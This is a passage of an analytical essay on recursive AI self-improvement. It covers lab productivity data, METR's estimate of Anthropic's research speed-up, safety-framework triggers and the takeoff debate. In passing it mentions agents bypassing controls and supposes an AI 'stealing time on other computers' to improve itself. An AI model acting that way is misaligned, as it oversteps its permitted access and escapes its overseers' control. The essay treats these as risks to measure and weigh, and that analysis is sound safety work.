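There is better evidence for the value of m, but that value may depend on a growing supply of chips. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a new method helps only laboratories with enough chips to use it, so better algorithms would stop raising capability if the supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have favoured methods that need more chips because they expected to have them, and with a fixed supply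 they might look for methods that suit it.

### What the companies' figures measure

Most of the evidence companies have published concerns h or something that contributes to it. Little concerns the return to research or how much of the AI's work reaches the next model.

| Measure | Result | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times as much a day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Output of one research task |
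| Poll of Anthropic research staff | Median of 4 times the output | Staff productivity, as staff judge it |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | Ability at a well-defined research task |
| Anthropic's research-judgment test | AI's choice judged better 51% of the time, later 64% | Ability to choose the next step |
| Agent running time at OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Amount of AI labour |
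| Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI | Highest on record in August 2026 | Amount of research activity |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been worth making, but presumably not if they had taken an engineer that long.

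Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues from the code figures that, if the new lines are as good as the old ones and no wordier, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The quality condition is demanding, since many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and only about equal by mid-2026.

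For the poll, 130 research staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI on the same projects. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than the poll result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

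Surveys of this kind have a poor record. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. People also find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Controlled trials avoid that problem, but in a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) said that they were increasingly missing the developers and tasks that AI was expected to help most. Its estimate of the speedup was therefore probably too low, while survey estimates are probably too high.

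The training-speed test asks Claude to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The difference between the two can be large. At Google, AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

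Results on a short task may also overstate what a company gets by running agents for longer. Cunningham and other METR researchers tested this on NanoGPT, a small model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but after a few thousand dollars they found almost nothing more. Returns to spending on human labour fell much less, and each 1% of extra speed cost about $2,500. If the same happens in a laboratory's own research, adding agents will help less and less.

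In the judgment test, Anthropic took 129 moments in real work when a researcher had gone off course, showed a model what had happened up to then, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared that answer with the researcher's choice. Picking moments when people did badly favours the model. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time at the bad ones and 20% at the good ones would win 42% of the time overall.

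A separate experiment offers rare evidence of operational closure. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open AI safety problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so much of the apparent gain might have been lost before it helped anyone build a new model. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

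OpenAI's figure for agent time measures running time, so an agent that takes twice as long over a task adds twice as much to the total. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per person has risen as agents have spread, but so has OpenAI's supply of chips. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

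METR's latest tests of public models may help explain why people still intervene. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR staff had models design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful. If tasks that call for judgment are weak links in research, rapid progress on other tasks will raise h by less than one might expect.

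### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the whole loop. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

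Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

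METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure.

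### Why a doubling of speed doesn't settle the question

A loop can double the speed of progress without being self-amplifying. Suppose a laboratory's staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, which would raise AI capability at a speed of 1 if AI gave no help. With a reproduction number of 0.5, that progress leads to another 0.5 through the loop, which leads to another 0.25, and so on. The total is

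1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

which is 2 when R is 0.5.

| Reproduction number R | Speed once it has settled, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to reproduction numbers (R) between 0.23 and 0.67. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling in speed, the speed due to AI is 1.8 and R is 0.44. AI probably also gave some help before October 2025, which would make the present R higher, since a rise in R from 0.2 to 0.6 also doubles the speed. These figures are close to the 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' inputs. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates are rough, so it could be luck.

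This assumes that the speed has settled, but it may still be rising. A loop whose R had recently passed 1 would also double in speed as it accelerated. If the laboratory stopped adding staff and chips, the two cases could be told apart, because the percentage growth rate would fall with R below 1 and keep rising with R above 1. No leading laboratory has tried this, so researchers have to estimate from spending data how much of the progress came from added staff and chips.

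Growth in benchmark scores can also speed up for reasons other than the loop. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding in practice, and companies have deliberately worked on them. People could have produced a burst of progress by adopting that kind of training, without any help from AI. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

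### What should trigger safeguards

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which they must add safeguards, and most of the thresholds describe what a model can do. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities.

A capability trigger can take effect before anyone uses the model for research. Outsiders can repeat the test, and the company knows which model to restrict. The trigger would also apply to Alder's model while the company was still only selling access to it, which matters because Alder could start using the model to help develop its successor the next day.

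Such triggers depend on tests that can still distinguish one model from the next. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, which made the company less confident about how much AI was speeding up its research. A capability test also can't detect a change in the loop. If Birch stopped requiring people to approve experiments, its model's score would stay the same while more of the model's work reached the next training run.

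Process measures would detect that change. They include the share of AI-written changes that nobody reviews, how researchers divide their time, the share of the research budget spent on computing rather than people, and how often agents bypass controls. They could detect a strong loop that uses a weaker model, as at Birch. But they are easier to manipulate, since a company could count a single click as human review, and they usually detect a problem only after the AI has begun doing the work.

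Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of the research process, and the company's experience shows how hard such a threshold can be to apply. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A small change in the baseline or method could have put the result on either side of 2, and the public could not see the data.

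METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

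A speed trigger also can't show whether a loop amplifies itself, but it is still useful because fast progress can be dangerous either way. A company that wants to know whether its loop amplifies itself also has to measure the loop, and it should repeat the assessment whenever it changes how it uses an old model, not only when it trains a new one.

### Data that companies could publish

The most useful figure would probably be the computing power used to train each model since 2024. Researchers could then tell whether algorithmic efficiency has been growing threefold a year, which puts the threshold at 15%, or tenfold, which puts it at 7%. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI workers, and how fast each part is growing. That would improve the estimate of k and give a value for h that doesn't depend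 on a survey.

A company could measure h more directly by giving randomly chosen teams an older or a newer model for several weeks. If the models were one ECI point apart, a loop at the threshold would make the teams with the newer model about 15% more productive, which would be hard to detect because research output is so uneven. If the models were five points apart, those teams would be more than twice as productive as the others.

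Another experiment would vary how many researchers and how many chips each team gets, to find out whether one can replace the other. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little but doubling both would add a lot, a shortage of chips is limiting the loop.

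None of these figures would show how much of the AI's work never reaches the next model. To measure that, a company could sample the improvements that AI proposed and report how many passed testing, how many reached a main training run, and how long they took to get there. It could report separately on the improvements that people had to correct.

In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Allocations to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI published the changes in chip allocation but not the change in the pace of research, which would have shown how much that work depended on having the strongest model.

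OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards RSI. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Companies could publish much of the missing data as ratios and growth rates, such as the share of research spending that goes on AI workers. Competitors would learn little from these figures about how to train a better model.

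## What the answer means for takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people usually forecast it as either fast or slow. That label combines four separate forecasts: when improvements start to amplify, how fast the amplification runs, how long it lasts and how widely it spreads. Someone can be right about one and wrong about the others. Birch's loop might start to amplify this year and run out of easy discoveries before anyone outside the company notices. Alder's might start ten years later and transform the company in six months, whether or not its rivals keep up.

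### Neutrons that arrive late

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the return on "cognitive reinvestment" as the main unknown. This return is how much ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to get better algorithms or more computing power. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, but adds that he isn't arguing by analogy.

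A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape. The pile's reproduction number, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until k passed 1. The count then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

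The count grew slowly because k was only 1.0006 and some neutrons came late. About 0.6% of the neutrons came from the fragments of split atoms, which take time to decay. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the pile would have passed the same threshold by the same margin, but the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the growth that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

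In AI research, the late neutrons correspond to improvements that have to wait for something slow, such as a new chip factory. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains without such a wait, for instance by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other computers.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. If k is well below 1, improvement fizzles. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the economy. If k is far above 1 even without the late improvements, there is an explosion. The argument for the first outcome is that most problems need exponentially more work for each further step, so the gain is only the logarithm of the work. For example, an AI that puts 1,000 units of work into itself gains about 6.908. Reinvesting that gain brings the total to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

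Yudkowsky leans towards an explosion, partly because of evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the one before it, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve. People have also never been able to use their inventions to make their own brains larger or faster, as an AI could. The evolutionary evidence is indirect, since natural selection improved brains by trial and error, and AI research may get harder at a different rate.

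### Tools that improve tools

The economist Robin Hanson expected improvement to spread across the economy rather than stay inside one project. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this. ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.) Hanson points out that one kind of tool often helps to improve another, and that the chain sometimes leads back to the first. A set of tools can then improve quickly for a while, but such bursts usually run out. Hanson counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

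Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should build computer tools to help it build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had shown the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a feedback loop and a long head start, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

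Yudkowsky attributed the failure to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input again or changes how the competitor works. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term. The concept seems to combine what Burtsev calls gain and delay. The mouse may have made Engelbart's programmers quicker, but it didn't make them much better at inventing things. Both explanations fit the facts, and we can't tell from a single case which is right.

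Hanson kept to this view. His book *The Age of Em* gives fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team could overtake the world, in a passage Muehlhauser reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). Hanson claims, for example, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research. In a 2019 post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he wrote that innovation rarely comes in lumps large enough for a sudden local takeoff.

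Hanson still forecast fast growth. In a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, he expected the world economy to go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling every week to month once the new kind of growth arrived. He and Yudkowsky both thought drastic acceleration was possible, and disagreed mainly about how widely it would spread.

### Whether a leader pulls away

Yudkowsky compares two kinds of competition. Countries copy each other's technology, so China could grow at 8% a year while Australia, which was richer, grew at 3%. Chimpanzees could not copy the genes that improved human brains, so they fell further behind. Trailing AI projects might fall behind in the same way if the projects' designs were so different that an improvement to one was useless to the others.

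In Burtsev's two-laboratory network, when Alder and Birch are evenly matched and only the feedback delay holds them back, the gap between them is multiplied each round by their own reproduction number minus the transfer. With a reproduction number of 1.3 and a transfer of 0.1, the gap grows by 20% a round. If the transfer rises to 0.5, the gap shrinks by 20% a round, although both laboratories improve faster than before.

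In this calculation, the gap between the leader and its rival disappears at any level of return if every gain passes to the rival in full. Yudkowsky argues that very high returns would still let one project win almost regardless of other conditions, because the leader could use an improvement to shut out a rival seven days behind before the rival could copy it. He expected one project to win, but accepted that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing, which made him take Hanson's view more seriously. He also thought that policy might decide a close case.

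### What counts as slow

In a 2018 essay that Cunningham quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a fast takeoff as something like a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one as a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. He also proposed a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than modern growth.

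Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would have almost as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the strongest ones arrive. Christiano thought the best objection was that chimpanzees are only somewhat less clever than people but are useless at science. His reply was that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness. AI now writes a large amount of code despite being well short of full autonomy, which supports Christiano on this point but doesn't show how fast the later stages will be.

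There is also some historical support for the test. According to AI Impacts, world output seems never to have doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, except before about 3000 BC. But there have been few large accelerations to learn from.

The test can also give odd results. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI produces a tiny part of world output, and the rest grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, the four-year doubling ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the test counts the takeoff as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins about four months before the four-year doubling ends, so the test no longer counts the takeoff as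 slow. Neither case involves a sudden breakthrough or requires AI progress to happen inside one small group.

The main disagreements between these writers sort as follows.

| Question | Positions | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Will weaker AI change the world before stronger AI arrives? | Christiano thought so, while others expect little effect below some level | Capability |
| Can one project leave the others behind? | Yudkowsky thought it probable and Hanson unlikely | Structure |
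| Why did Engelbart's team not take off? | Yudkowsky blamed a weak loop and Hanson the lack of a large community | Structure |
| How much does greater intelligence help research? | Yudkowsky expected large returns, and Hanson no vast advantage over its use in other tasks | Both |

The last question concerns both system structure and capability level, because the return depends on how capable the AI is, how hard the remaining problems are, and how much of its work gets used.

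### Dates from a model

Burtsev simulates the finite-frontier example over time to show how much the strength of feedback could matter. Only the gain differs between runs, and the AGI and ASI markers are again 50% and 80% of the way to the limit.

| Gain | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between | When the reproduction number is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 | Never |
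| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 | Never |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 | For a while, ending well before AGI |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 | From the start until between AGI and ASI |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 | From the start until after ASI |

With a gain of 0.5, the loop never comes close to amplifying a small lead, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback because the AI's help adds up over decades. The loop can therefore have a large effect without passing the threshold.

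With a gain of 3, the reproduction number stays just above 1 for about five years. Burtsev's equation implies that the speed of progress, measured on the capability scale, changes by less than 1% during those years. Without feedback, it would have fallen by 38% over the same range because the problems get harder. Someone watching from outside would see steady progress and have no reason to suspect that a self-amplifying stage had begun or ended, even though the stage leaves a permanent lead.

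Stronger feedback shortens the later stages most, because its effects compound. Going from no gain to a gain of 15 cuts the time to AGI to about a fifth, and the time from AGI to ASI to 1/160. At a gain of 15, getting from AGI to ASI takes 0.45 years, which is less than the half-year feedback delay, so improvements made after AGI can't speed up research before the system reaches ASI. All the AI help during that period comes from systems that had not yet reached the AGI marker.

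Burtsev chose the gains, the two markers and the rate at which progress gets harder for illustration, and current data can't determine their values, so none of these dates is a forecast. The 24 years in the first row come from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050. Those experts presumably allowed for some help from AI, so using their date for a world without that help may count it twice. Comparing the rows is more useful than relying on any single number, but the comparison also depends on the frontier becoming infinitely hard at capability 1.

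### When improvement stays narrow

A loop that runs on narrow abilities can amplify without making AI much better at most work. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, software efficiency accelerates if the direct feedback and the feedback through AI, p + qm, add up to more than 1. For the broad abilities that affect the economy to accelerate as well, the condition is

p + qm + z > 1

When software efficiency rises by 1%, the strength of its effect on broad ability changes by z percent. If better software always helps broad ability in the same proportion, z is zero. Birch's earlier figures give p + qm = 1.25. Adding a z of −0.3 gives 0.95, so Birch's software accelerates but its model's broad abilities do not.

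A negative z seems plausible. A computer can quickly check whether a training program runs faster, but finding out whether advice to a business was good may take months and require scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in messier work stayed slow. The acceleration might broaden if one of the discoveries were an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

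Acceleration in software may itself be only a growth spurt, as in the earlier example of a training run with two stages. A low ceiling can also end a spurt. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, however good the AI working on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of network. If so, early gains would be a poor guide to how long the loop can continue.

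Feedback loops that run through chips and robots may last longer than loops that run through software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that some people expect an algorithmic explosion lasting three to twelve months, while others expect chips and robots to accelerate growth over five to twenty years. It suggests that the software loop would probably run into diminishing returns fairly quickly, whereas robots that build robots could continue up to physical limits. The article also cites Davidson's estimate that automating AI research could possibly fit ten years of progress into one but would most likely fit three, which would still be a very fast takeoff by most standards, though a limited one.

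### More researchers than the work can use

Fully automated research could give a laboratory millions of AI researchers, but they can't all work at once on steps that depend on one another. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Even an unlimited number of today's engineers couldn't do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

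Trammell calls the means of dividing and recombining such work "parallelization technology". Examples include better simulators, which let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of agents. Research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Suppose Birch has 1,000 AI researchers and tools that would let 10,000 work usefully. If the number of researchers quadruples every year and the capacity of the tools only doubles, the tools become the limit after about three years and four months.

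Takeoff depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the researchers, the usual forecast still holds. If they lag behind the researchers but outpace the technology they help to improve, an explosion can still happen, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a lasting acceleration. Nobody has good measurements of this. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents begin to repeat each other's work.

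AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share every result. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many can work together, but not to remove the limit on that number. Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

### Experiments and buildings

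AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to final training runs. If a laboratory has a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher can run a hundredth as many experiments as before.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether more researchers can make up for too few chips, but got conflicting results. One reason for the uncertainty, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Computing power for those runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's supply of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. If every useful experiment needed a fixed fraction of the largest run's computing power, a laboratory whose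 chips grew with the world supply could run roughly a quarter fewer experiments each year than the year before.

The reply to this worry is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Trammell expects AI systems to improve their "research taste" much faster than people can, and more efficient software also lets the same chips run more tests. If software alone drove the explosion, the largest runs would not grow, so experiments would not have to grow either. This reply is convincing for ideas that work the same way at every model size, but weaker for ideas that researchers can judge only in a very large model, since good taste can reduce the number of tests but not the chips each one needs.

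Even if software keeps improving, a company needs enough chips, power and buildings to run it. Burtsev models this by assuming that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the available computing power grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario with a gain of 3, this limit has no effect if a company has eight times the computing power it needs when it reaches AGI. If it has only twice what it needs, the step from AGI to ASI takes about 16 years instead of 12.

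The same limit matters far more in the fastest scenario. With a gain of 15, the software for ASI is ready less than half a year after AGI, but a company with eight times the necessary computing power would wait about ten years to run it. If computing power instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of chips has recently, the wait would be about two years. Software could therefore improve explosively while the AI that anyone can use improves fairly slowly. Burtsev chose these figures for illustration too, and a discovery that cut the computing power needed for ASI would shorten the wait.

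Politics can slow construction further. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Does takeoff have to wait for human-level AI?

Takeoff by definition starts at about human level, but the amplification behind it begins before AGI in all three of Burtsev's scenarios where it happens. So it would be wrong to infer from Good's argument that amplification can't begin until an AI matches its human designers.

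Yudkowsky gives a more general reason. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, though it may have needed between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better. An AI could fall between the two: it could be less clever than a computer scientist but try many more designs, and use each improvement immediately in its next search. In 2013 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would need much more than an improved optimising compiler, but much less than an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann that ran fast and in many copies.

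New systems keep reaching new combinations of cleverness and amount of search, and so far none has set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky concludes that the next one probably won't either, but that the cumulative chance grows with each new combination. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of an explosion after 69 of them would be about 50%.

Yudkowsky also takes seriously the opposite case, in which people might have to keep making the improvements until the AI could do real computer science. This resembles Hall's point about chimpanzees, but it applies to an AI that works alone. At Birch, people can choose the experiments while the model writes the code, so the loop can amplify even with an AI that could make no progress by itself. The inference fails because it treats the AI's abilities as those of the whole laboratory.

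### Does an existing loop guarantee takeoff?

A self-improvement loop leads to takeoff only if its returns outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Engelbart's team had a loop, and so does a compiler that compiles itself, but neither took off. Some conclude that takeoff is only a matter of time because AI already helps to build AI, but current estimates leave open whether any laboratory's loop returns enough.

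Even a loop that amplifies today may not lead to takeoff. Burtsev's loop with a gain of 3 stops amplifying well before AGI. Progress in a real laboratory could slow sooner if the remaining problems got harder faster than in the model, or if the tools for coordinating AI researchers didn't keep up with their growing number. Inferring takeoff from the existence of a loop ignores how strong the loop is and how its strength may change.

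Rejecting the inference still leaves reason for concern. A loop too weak to amplify can still bring powerful AI years closer, as it does with a gain of 0.5. Such a loop can also become stronger without a new discovery about AI, for instance if Alder copies Birch's automatic tests or two rivals begin to share their results.
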